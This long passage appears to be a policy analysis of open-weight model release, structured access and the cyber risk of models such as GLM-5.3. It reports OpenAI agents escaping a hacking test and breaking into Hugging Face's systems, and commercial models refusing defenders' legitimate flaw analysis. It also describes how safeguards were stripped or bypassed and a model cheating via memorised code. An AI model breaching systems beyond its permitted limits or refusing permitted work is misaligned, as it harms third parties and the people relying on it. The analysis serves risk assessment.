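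GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data was unlabelled. It scored 0.60 on the subjects it was meant to lose, while filtering scored 0.85 because unlabelled virology papers went into the training data as ordinary text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) addressed the same problem with an earlier method of this kind. Labelling data at scale is expensive, and even a few mislabelled documents may be enough to teach a large model something dangerous.

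For an open release, a developer could delete the sensitive modules, publish the rest of the model, and keep the complete version on its own servers for vetted users. People who downloaded the public version could not switch a deleted module back on, because it would not be in the file. They could try to retrain the model, but Roland and colleagues tested retraining much less severely than O'Brien and colleagues did. Their simulated attacker had about half a million tokens of training text, compared with 300 million. Roland and colleagues describe this as a limited adversary and expect a stronger one to recover some of the knowledge.

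It is also unclear how well the method would work on a leading model. The largest model Roland and colleagues trained with it had 5 billion parameters. Up to that size, larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the deleted subject. But the researchers note in a blog post that larger models were still better at the subject in absolute terms, and absolute ability is what would help an attacker. They have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its production models and says it is not sure it ever will.

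*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) applies a similar idea to models that have already finished their main training. The method adds new parameters to the model, concentrates the hazardous knowledge in them, and removes them before release, so developers could avoid retraining a model from scratch. But some of that knowledge stays in the original weights, and the method relies on a light round of unlearning to remove it. Other teams have repeatedly reversed unlearning, so that step needs especially rigorous testing.

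### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, several of which concern protection inside the weights. One is how to filter training data at scale. Researchers do not know whether filters that work on English text will work across many languages, or on images and video. Larger models may also learn more from each example, which would require filters to miss fewer documents. Developers may discover a mistake only at the end of a long training run, when they would have to start again to fix it.

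Another question is whether a model can infer something dangerous from harmless material. Language models sometimes combine facts from separate documents into conclusions that none of the documents states. A filter that checks each document separately could miss this, and no theory yet predicts when it will happen.

The open-book result raises the question of whether filtering still offers some protection once a model has access to the web. It might, because human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, and a model that knows no virology might likewise be worse at searching for it and making sense of the results. Researchers could test this fairly directly, but Casper and colleagues knew of no one who had done so in large models. They also found no tamper-resistant safeguard against information supplied to the model.

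Some researchers have proposed training models on false information about dangerous procedures, so that anyone who removes the safeguards would get wrong answers. So far, models trained this way do not reliably give false answers to related questions, and the training can damage their other knowledge.

How to test safeguards is also unsettled. Most studies of tamper resistance use fine-tuning, but people can alter a model in other ways, and a defence that stops one kind of attack may fail against another. TamperBench covers more ground than earlier work, but it focuses on refusals and largely does not test protection that relies on a model lacking dangerous knowledge.

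Developers have published little evidence on whether safeguards survive in open weights. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, two of them in no more than three sentences. None of the ten mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only OpenAI reported fine-tuning its model, gpt-oss, for harmful purposes before release to see what it could do. Companies may have done work they did not report, but Casper and colleagues note that private developers have little incentive to build strong safeguards for open models, since any safeguard will withstand only a limited amount of tampering.

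### How far protection reduces permanence

Safeguards inside the weights do not make a release reversible. They can only reduce what the developer gives away permanently.

Refusals trained into published weights do very little to reduce the risk of deliberate misuse. They are still worth having, because they stop an unmodified model from giving dangerous answers to a child, a customer or someone acting on impulse. But a person who wants a model without refusals can get a copy from someone who has already removed them. The risk therefore depends much less on the skill of the average user than on the skill of the most capable person willing to share a modified model.

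Filtering dangerous material out of the training data can reduce misuse more than refusals can, at least for specialised scientific knowledge. An attacker then has to gather the missing material and retrain the model, and someone with the expertise to choose that material needs the model's help less. The protection is weaker where a web search would supply the answer. As with refusals, if one group retrains the model and uploads it, everyone else can skip the work. Filtering could therefore delay misuse for years or for a few weeks, depending on how hard the material is to find and whether anyone able to retrain the model wants to share the result.

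A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should assume that its refusals will fail, and judge the model by what it can do with web access after determined retraining.

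## Forms of access that can be narrowed or ended

Attackers can remove most safeguards from weights they hold, so a developer that wants to keep control of a model has to control access to it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this approach, in which people use an AI system through an interface that limits what they can do and gives them too little information to build an unrestricted copy.

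Shevlane starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and share a weights file, but they can also use the model without having the file. He thinks that publishing only some of the information works badly for technology with both good and harmful uses, because no amount of information allows only the good ones. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive answers, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. This stopped only the users who couldn't replace the code, and anyone who found a substitute online had full use of the model.

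A developer can limit access in several ways and often combines them.

| Measure | What outsiders get | What someone can observe | What triggers a change | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Answers from a model on the developer's servers | Accounts, requests and answers | Misuse, or a newly found danger | Answers already given |
| Vetted access | The same, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Also who the users are and what they say they want | A broken rule, or wider need | What users have learned or passed on |
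| Staged release | A weaker version, or access for a smaller group, first | Effects of each stage | Evidence from the stage before | Any weights already published |
| Timed hold | No weights until a set date | Test results during the hold | The date, unless tests reveal a serious problem | The release, once it happens |
| Deposit with a third party | Whatever the agreed rules allow | The third party's own records | Conditions set in advance | Any copy the third party hands over |

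### Hosted access

Shevlane divides the controls on a hosted model into two groups. Use controls limit who may use the system and for what. A developer that does not want its language model to diagnose illness could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want the model for diagnosis. Turning those customers away leaves the model's knowledge intact for everyone else. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls.

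OpenAI's service for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, was an early example of access that could be narrowed. OpenAI allowed uses it considered safe, such as picking keywords out of a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It could change the rules as it learned more. These controls work even when the model can't distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones.

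Researchers can still study the inside of a model that is hosted. Shevlane suggests that they could send the developer an analysis program, and the developer would run it and return the results. A developer can also share a model's output without giving access to the model. In 2020 DeepMind gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions about the structure of the virus behind COVID-19, before it had built any interface for them.

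Some products need a local copy of the model, such as a self-driving car, which cannot rely on a constant internet connection. Shevlane describes ways to restrict such copies, including encrypted weights that work properly only with a secret key, and licence keys that expire. An expiring key would make a local copy nearly revocable, but he considers it less secure than hosting, and the developer still could not monitor what the user did.

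Misuse is the most obvious weakness of hosted access. A host can see each request, but an attacker can split a harmful task into requests that look innocent, or spread them over several accounts. Monitoring gives the host a chance to notice and intervene, though often after the first harmful answers have gone out.

The developer can also cause harm itself, without any misuse by an outside customer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI could stop its agents, but that didn't undo the intrusion.

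Theft would remove the main advantage of hosting, because a stolen weights file is as hard to recall as a published one. Unlike publication, it would also give honest researchers and businesses no access to the weights. Shevlane therefore counts strong security against theft among the basic requirements of structured access. No theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, which is mildly reassuring, though a careful thief would try to avoid discovery.

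Someone can also copy a model without stealing its weights, by collecting its answers and using them to train another model. Shevlane calls this model stealing and suggests limiting how many requests each user can make. Such limits slow the copying, but strict ones would hurt large customers, who may have good reasons to send millions of requests. Closing an account later does not retrieve the answers already collected. A copy should learn less about topics the original refused to discuss, which gives a host another reason to maintain the model's refusals even though users sometimes get around them.

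### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. It believed the smaller versions would be less useful for causing harm, for example because they wrote less convincing fake news.

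The gaps between releases gave OpenAI and outside researchers time to study how people might misuse the model and how well software could detect text it generated. When OpenAI published the largest version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That was a reason to continue, but fairly weak evidence of safety, because OpenAI could not see what people did with the earlier versions on their own computers, and someone who posts machine-written propaganda has no reason to label it.

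Shevlane also criticises the method because the smaller versions of GPT-2 were worse at everything, so holding back the larger ones delayed harmless uses as much as harmful ones. Users could also modify each version once they had it. He therefore calls the GPT-2 release selective disclosure, not structured access.

The following year, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access instead, partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared that people could use an open model to mass-produce disinformation. Staging works better with hosted access because the host can see what users do at each stage and return to an earlier one. Publishing weights in stages still has some use if a small version can reveal a problem that would be worse in a large one. It helps less when a dangerous ability appears only in the largest version, because the earlier stages give no warning.

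### Mythos Preview and vetted access

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, through its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic restricted the model because it feared misuse, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* in The Straits Times.

This kind of vetted access suits cybersecurity well because defenders who get a powerful model first can find and fix some flaws before attackers have a similar tool. The developer can end a participant's access, but the participant will still know about any flaws they found, so the developer has to trust them to keep the details private until a fix is ready.

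Defenders' head start lasts until attackers can get a comparable model. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on Chrome's JavaScript engine, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 produced working attacks about as often as Mythos Preview. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, so on this measure the head start lasted between four and five months. The Straits Times reports a similar estimate from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems.

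Both figures are approximate. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and one set of tests does not cover every kind of attack. A government with its own capable model could also have secretly closed the gap much sooner.

Defenders' progress in four or five months depends on people as well as models. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article by the Italian technology company noze, describes an earlier experiment in which AI agents searched 60 software projects for new flaws. The agents produced 759 crashes, but only nine unique, previously unknown flaws remained after researchers checked the results by hand. Researchers may waste less time with a stronger model, but someone still has to confirm each flaw, write a repair and persuade users to install it.

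Vetting also leaves out defenders who haven't been approved. After the July break-in, Hugging Face wanted AI models to help investigate, but leading American models declined because of their guardrails, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Hugging Face used Z.ai's earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, instead. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) mentions a similar case, in which a commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in a volunteer maintainer's own software. Faster vetting would help in such cases, but a victim may need help within hours, and a small project may not know to apply in advance.

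### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Unlike vetted access, which excludes people from the start, a suspension takes a model away from people who already rely on it. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to American citizens, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. It may have had no quick way to check its users' citizenship, since an email address and a payment card do not establish it.

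DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the order came one day before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. On 23 June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the Trump administration, concerned about safety and national security, was still debating how to release the two models, so the interruption lasted at least several days. Anthropic later restored access to Fable 5.

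The suspension shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide almost immediately. This would have mattered a great deal if the government had been right about an urgent danger. Access was later restored, so the restriction was also reversible in the sense that matters to a developer or regulator.

The cutoff was less reversible for users. A business that had built Fable 5 into a product had to stop the service or move it to another model, which meant rewriting instructions and repeating tests. Restoring access did not make up for the lost time. Foreign customers also learned that a decision in Washington could cut them off without warning, and some of them may prefer a weaker model that they can run themselves.

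The South China Morning Post described Chinese developers as courting users who wanted alternatives to Western models because of high prices and geopolitics. Shares in Z.ai's parent company closed 32.8 per cent higher on the day the article covered. Investors were reacting to the new model as well as to the suspension, so the rise does not measure how many customers switched. GLM-5.2 was a cheaper but somewhat weaker substitute. DeepLearning.AI's article cites a ranking that put it third, behind Fable 5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, though it offered similar skills to Opus 4.8 for as little as a quarter of the cost.

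Shevlane anticipates the objection that structured access gives developers too much power, and replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules on who gets access. He also questions whether open release spreads power as widely as people assume. Giving everyone a copy lets each person use the model but gives them no say in how others use it. Some tools also mainly help people who are already powerful, such as AI for workplace monitoring, which employees cannot use on their employers.

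His reply is strongest against the claim that open release is automatically democratic, but it is less helpful to a customer who needs a service to keep running. In June 2026 a government helped decide who could use a model, and the customers lost access as a result. Public rules would need to cover how access ends as well as who gets it. They could require notice, a stated reason and a quick appeal, with an exception for emergencies. Customers can protect themselves by testing a second supplier or keeping an older open-weight model that could take over essential work.

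### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 and said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights so that it could test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai's page *GLM-5.3* says that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as the company extended the model's later training. In eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Gabriel Wagner of the research organisation Concordia AI says that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

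During the two weeks when Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights, customers could still use the hosted model, either through subscriptions that started at $18 a month or by paying for what they used. eWeek reports that Z.ai reserved the most sensitive hacking features for vetted security partners and added safeguards to reject malicious requests from others.

Z.ai then published the weights, though accounts differ on the day. KIberblick gives 28 August, the date Z.ai had promised, while noze's *GLM-5.3*, a second article by the Italian company, gives 25 August. Reports also differ on the model's size and licence. Z.ai's page lists 753 billion parameters, so eWeek's figure of 700 billion looks rounded. Before the release, noze had expected the standard MIT License, which Z.ai had used for GLM-5.2. The published licence is close to it, but a company that sells access to AI models must pass a security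 review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially if it and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion over 12 months. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash does have the MIT License, which may explain some of the confusion.

A hold like this lets the developer improve the model's safeguards while it still has the only copy. Its partners can use the model to look for flaws in important software, and everyone else gets some warning that a stronger tool will soon be available to attackers.

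Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested the version Z.ai officially released, and that the model refused none of the offensive tasks. KIberblick says that outsiders cannot judge what the two weeks achieved, which is fair for Z.ai's internal work. But if the company hoped to make the published model refuse requests for cyberattacks, the result suggests that it did not succeed.

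Better refusals would have lasted only until someone altered the weights, as Anthropic's researchers did. According to Kumari, they weakened the model's refusals, and the model kept most of its normal abilities.

The search for flaws probably did more good, but two weeks is a short time for it. Z.ai opened a public register of flaws that it and its partners had found in 269 open-source projects. On 18 August, according to noze, the register listed 2,436 findings, of which 1,097 were critical or of high severity. Z.ai had disclosed the details of only 53 and was keeping the rest private. Some of those may already have had a repair that users had not yet installed, so it is unclear how many were still open, but much work remained ten days before the promised release. The total also doesn't measure the model's skill alone, because one partner, Clouditera Security, had submitted 56 per cent of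 the findings.

Z.ai could have tied the release to a condition, such as repairs for most of the serious flaws, instead of a date. Defenders would then have had time in proportion to the work. But overstretched volunteers would in effect have decided when Z.ai could release its product, and attackers with other models could have found some of the same flaws during the wait. A date is easier to keep and for outsiders to check. A developer could combine the two by announcing a date and committing to extend the hold if specified problems remain.

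Once the hold ended, Z.ai could no longer control what people did with the model, as it acknowledged in a post that Axios reported. By 2 September users had downloaded the main model 94,403 times, according to noze, and compressed versions from the software company Unsloth another 74,544 times. Even the smallest compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes, so few people can run one at home. The new licence condition gives Z.ai some influence over the largest hosting companies, but those companies were unlikely to be the main danger.

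KIberblick argues that the release helped attackers less than the headlines implied, because anyone with the hardware to run GLM-5.3 could also have paid about $20 for hosted access. That is a good point about capability, but an attacker who runs a private copy no longer risks having an account closed or leaving a record of the attack.

### GPT-6 Astra's two levels of access

OpenAI has chosen restrictions without a fixed end date. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that the success rate of the company's models in capture-the-flag exercises rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In these exercises, players hack into a test system to find hidden data. OpenAI warned that later models might be able to help with complex intrusions, and said it was preparing a trusted access programme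 for qualifying users.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the level it calls Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Two days later OpenAI began a wider release of a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it planned to expand access and loosen the restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

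This arrangement lets most customers use the model for writing, research or ordinary programming while OpenAI limits one dangerous skill. OpenAI can admit more testers as it learns how they use the model, and remove them or tighten the rules if something goes wrong. Z.ai also had two levels of access in August, but it gave up that control when it published the weights.

People could still gain access to the restricted capabilities without approval. Users may find prompts that get past the public version's refusals, and a criminal could take over a vetted tester's account. OpenAI can fix the public version for everyone and close the stolen account, but it cannot undo an attack that has already succeeded. The arrangement also does not help defenders who face an emergency without approval, as Hugging Face did in July. OpenAI will have to decide how quickly to approve such defenders, and it has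 a commercial interest in whom it approves.

### Deposit with a trusted third party

A third party could make some of these decisions instead of the developer. Shevlane proposes a central organisation that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who may use which capabilities. It would especially help universities and other small developers, which may publish their weights because they cannot afford to run a secure service. Common rules would also make it harder for a company to favour its own customers. The organisation could keep its own records of use, so that outsiders would not have to rely on the developer's account.

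A narrower version would resemble software escrow, in which a supplier leaves a copy of its source code with an independent agent. The agent gives the code to the customer if, for example, the supplier goes out of business. An AI developer could deposit its weights with an agent that agrees to keep the model running for existing customers if the developer shuts down or abandons the model. This would give customers some protection against a sudden loss of service without requiring the developer to publish anything.

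The agent can end access later if it hosts the model, but not if it gives customers the weights. The contract must also define the trigger precisely, because a developer and its customers may disagree about whether a long interruption counts as abandonment.

A deposit might not have helped Fable 5's users in June 2026. An American agent would probably have had to obey the same government order as Anthropic. An agent abroad might have been able to keep the model available, but the US government could have treated sending the weights there as the transfer it wanted to prevent. Every extra copy also gives thieves another target, so the agent would need security at least as good as the developer's.

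## How much risk a release adds

To estimate the marginal risk of a release, a developer has to compare how much harm people would suffer if the weights were released and if they were not. Nobody can observe both outcomes. The estimate also depends on the alternative the developer imagines, which could be a world with no open models, one with last month's open models, or one where the same model runs only on the developer's servers.

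### Six steps and a worked example

Kapoor and colleagues adapted threat modelling, a method from computer security, into six steps for estimating this difference. In February 2024 they tried them on two threats, one of which was using software to find exploitable flaws in other software.

The assessor first defines the threat by identifying the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and what resources that person has. In this example the attackers may be lone hackers, small groups or states. Writing malware is a separate threat that needs its own analysis, though researchers often lump the two together. A master's thesis, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often describe attackers too vaguely, and proposes profiling each one by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These details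 can change the assessment, for example when a model needs hardware that only some attackers can afford.

The assessor next considers the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long had fuzzers (programs that feed software malformed input until it breaks) and Metasploit (a free toolkit for testing break-ins). They also need only one working flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. The assessor weighs this risk against existing defences. Companies layer their protections so that a single flaw does not expose everything, run flaw-finding tools on their own software, and pay outsiders who report problems.

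The assessor then asks how much risk an open model adds. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used an open model to automate the search for software flaws. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this, but it was unclear whether the tools used open models. It was also unclear how much keeping a model closed would help prevent misuse, since its host may get the same request from an attacker and from a programmer checking her own code.

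In the fifth step, the assessor considers how easily defenders could respond. Defenders can use language models too, and they have better access to their own systems than an intruder does. Finally, the assessor states the assumptions behind the estimate, which here were that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improved models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

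On those assumptions, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low. They reached the opposite conclusion about their other example, sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 with older techniques. But users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then run it on a laptop or even a phone. The developer could not enforce a ban on this use, and technical fixes could not reach models already in circulation. Nobody can recall the weights in either example, so permanence does not explain why the two judgments differ.

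The team also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. None of those six was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the risk to society, though that does not make them wrong.

The framework's designers acknowledge that it does not weigh risks against benefits or consider the downsides of withholding a model, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. It also leaves open who should bear the burden of proof. A developer that waits for evidence of added harm before holding back may get it only after publication, when it is too late, but requiring proof of safety first could keep the developer from ever publishing anything capable.

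### OpenAI's worst-case tests

OpenAI tried to get evidence of the risk before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises. This was a sensible way to test an open model because attackers can remove its refusals.

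OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and with o3, one of its closed models, which it had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Even after the hostile training, gpt-oss did worse overall than o3. It might slightly increase what people could do in biology compared with other open models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

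On the test of practical biological knowledge where gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model, the leading models scored within five points of the company's estimate for human experts, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. When several models score near the expert level, a test of this kind can barely distinguish them. A written test also cannot establish whether a novice could do the work in a laboratory.

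Scoring below o3 also does not show that gpt-oss carries less risk than o3 did, because OpenAI hosted o3 and could monitor its users.

The tests also could not cover later improvements in training methods and tools. OpenAI's team had skilled researchers and plenty of computing power, which probably put it ahead of most attackers in 2025, but not necessarily of those in 2028. The thesis reports that David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Canadian institute Mila, warned Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

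### Two assessments of GLM-5.3

Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in late August 2026 after its two-week hold. Within about five weeks, an American government body and a competing company had both published assessments of the model's cybersecurity capabilities.

The government body was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Kumari reports that on 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. CAISI based its estimate of a four-month gap with American systems on a combination of cyber benchmarks.

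CAISI had described its method that July in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its report on the model's predecessor. It downloaded the weights and ran them on servers it controlled. One benchmark, ExploitBench, covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model being tested receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. With credit for partial progress, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent.

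It then combines the benchmarks into one scale that accounts for the difficulty of each task. A model that leads another by 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the weaker model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, the stronger one should solve about ten out of eleven.

Anthropic's own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026), concluded that the release significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. According to Kumari, in 410 attempts at ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete working attacks and Mythos Preview produced 56, a difference small enough to be chance.

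A harder internal test asked models to take full control of what a program does next. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 per cent of 100 randomly chosen tasks. GLM-5.2, two other popular open models (Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and the older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. The numbers are small, but they bear directly on marginal risk because the test compared GLM-5.3 with open models that people could already download.

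The table shows these results alongside those from Z.ai and the security company Irregular. The rows use different tasks and scoring, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Tester | Task | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete attacks on V8 | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview, 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Full control of a program | 4% of tasks | Mythos, 6%; GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 0% |
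| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | 3 of 13 completed at least once | GPT-6 Astra, 9 of 10 in a separate assessment |
| Z.ai | Attacks on V8, with partial credit | 54.4% | Mythos 5, 78.0% |
| Z.ai | Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Mythos 5, 83.8% |

Z.ai's figures come from CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, which noted that nobody had independently verified them. Z.ai's V8 result looks much better than Anthropic's mainly because it counts partial progress. According to Z.ai's page on the model, the company also pooled what GLM-5.3 achieved across three revisions, which can only raise a score. Even so, both companies found the model much stronger than its predecessors.

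Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unreported flaws. In one session it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. The work took about a day and needed less than an hour of a researcher's attention. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working attack for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The researchers were experts who knew what to ask for and how to recognise success, so these cases are better evidence that the models save skilled attackers effort than that they help novices.

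Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that open ones are dangerous. According to Tom's Hardware, it was also considering a stock market listing and calling for regulation at the time. These interests are a reason to look for confirmation of its findings, and some exists. Anthropic said its findings on capability broadly matched CAISI's. On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation, which put GLM-5.3's ability to develop attacks at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

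The safeguards did little to limit what a determined person could get from the model. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, depending on the technique, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Kumari reports that several developers released modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch.

In August, before either assessment, Z.ai had argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source software developers and small security teams, not only to a few closed providers and their chosen customers. The Straits Times reported that the company did not immediately respond when asked about Irregular's later tests.

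These results make part of the 2024 example out of date. Kapoor and colleagues considered a tool that finds flaws, whereas GLM-5.3 can also turn some of them into working attacks. Their assumption that defenders would have the better tools held only for members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, who found more than 10,000 flaws with Mythos Preview. The judgement that open models add little risk here needs fresh evidence, and the evidence from August and September points to a real increase.

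The size of the increase is harder to estimate. Axios reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models such as Mythos, and that the security company Aisle claimed its own system outperformed Mythos in several tests. A well-funded attacker may therefore gain mostly speed, while a moderately skilled group that could not afford such researchers or tools probably gains more.

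### The open-weight lag

Open-weight lag is the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and in an open-weight one. It roughly measures the defenders' head start. Testers estimate it by finding the closed model that an open one most resembles and counting the months between their releases.

The UK's AI Security Institute compared GLM-5.2 with older models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that the gap depended on the type of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a specific hacking skill, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a model almost seven months older. The attack on one of these networks involves 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

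| Source | What it compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | General ability | 6 to 12 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
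| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | About 4 months |

The estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute, appears in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. It is the oldest in the table and covers general ability, so it does not contradict the shorter lags that the two governments later found for hacking. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 differ by about two months because the model was better at hacking than at other things. AISI's figures differ because a model can have the individual skills and still lose track of what it is doing in a long attack. AISI treats the result from simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also says it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up for them.

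Even within cybersecurity, different benchmarks can rank the same models differently. CAISI found Mythos Preview well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at attacking V8 but slightly behind it at capture-the-flag exercises. How far an open model appears to be from the frontier can therefore depend on how the tester combines the two results.

The marginal risk of releasing an open model four months behind a closed one depends on who could already use the closed model. If it was on sale to the public, attackers may already have found ways to misuse it, and the open release mainly removes the monitoring. If only vetted users had it, the open release gives most people the ability for the first time. GLM-5.3 is closer to the second case, because CAISI's comparison included American models that were available only to vetted users.

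The lag also doesn't measure price, which matters because a criminal who can afford dozens of attempts may accept a cheaper model that is less likely to succeed on each one. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported similar concerns about GLM-5.2, which cost roughly half as much to run as the leading American models.

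### From a test score to harm

For a model that succeeds in a test to cause real harm, someone has to want to cause harm, get the model running, choose a target that has not installed the relevant update, get past whoever is monitoring the network, and then do something damaging or profitable with the access. Most tests measure one or two of these steps. AISI's simulated networks, for example, have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

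Some successful tests are also weaker evidence of capability than they appear. When Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, code the model had memorised in training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined, according to Help Net Security. In some runs it gave an early clue, and in others it only supported a finding the model had already made. The model would not have this help with a company's private code. Memorisation is a much less likely explanation for the unreported browser flaws that Anthropic's researchers found with the model, so the caution applies to particular tests and does not show that the model lacks the capability.

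Besides hacking, ransomware gangs need ways to launder money, buyers for stolen access, and people to negotiate with victims. The blogger joshuasaxe181906, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task limits most of this criminal economy. On that view, improving a model's ability to attack browsers may change little by itself, but a private AI agent that is merely competent at many tasks could change a great deal, and few benchmarks would detect that change.

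Sexual imagery made with open models shows how weak the link between test scores and harm can be. By early 2024, according to Kapoor and colleagues, people had used these models to create vast amounts of it, and several incidents with identifiable victims had been documented. The models were far less capable than today's image models and would not have alarmed anyone testing for catastrophic risks. They caused harm because they were cheap and easy to use, many people wanted to misuse them, and the victims had little protection.

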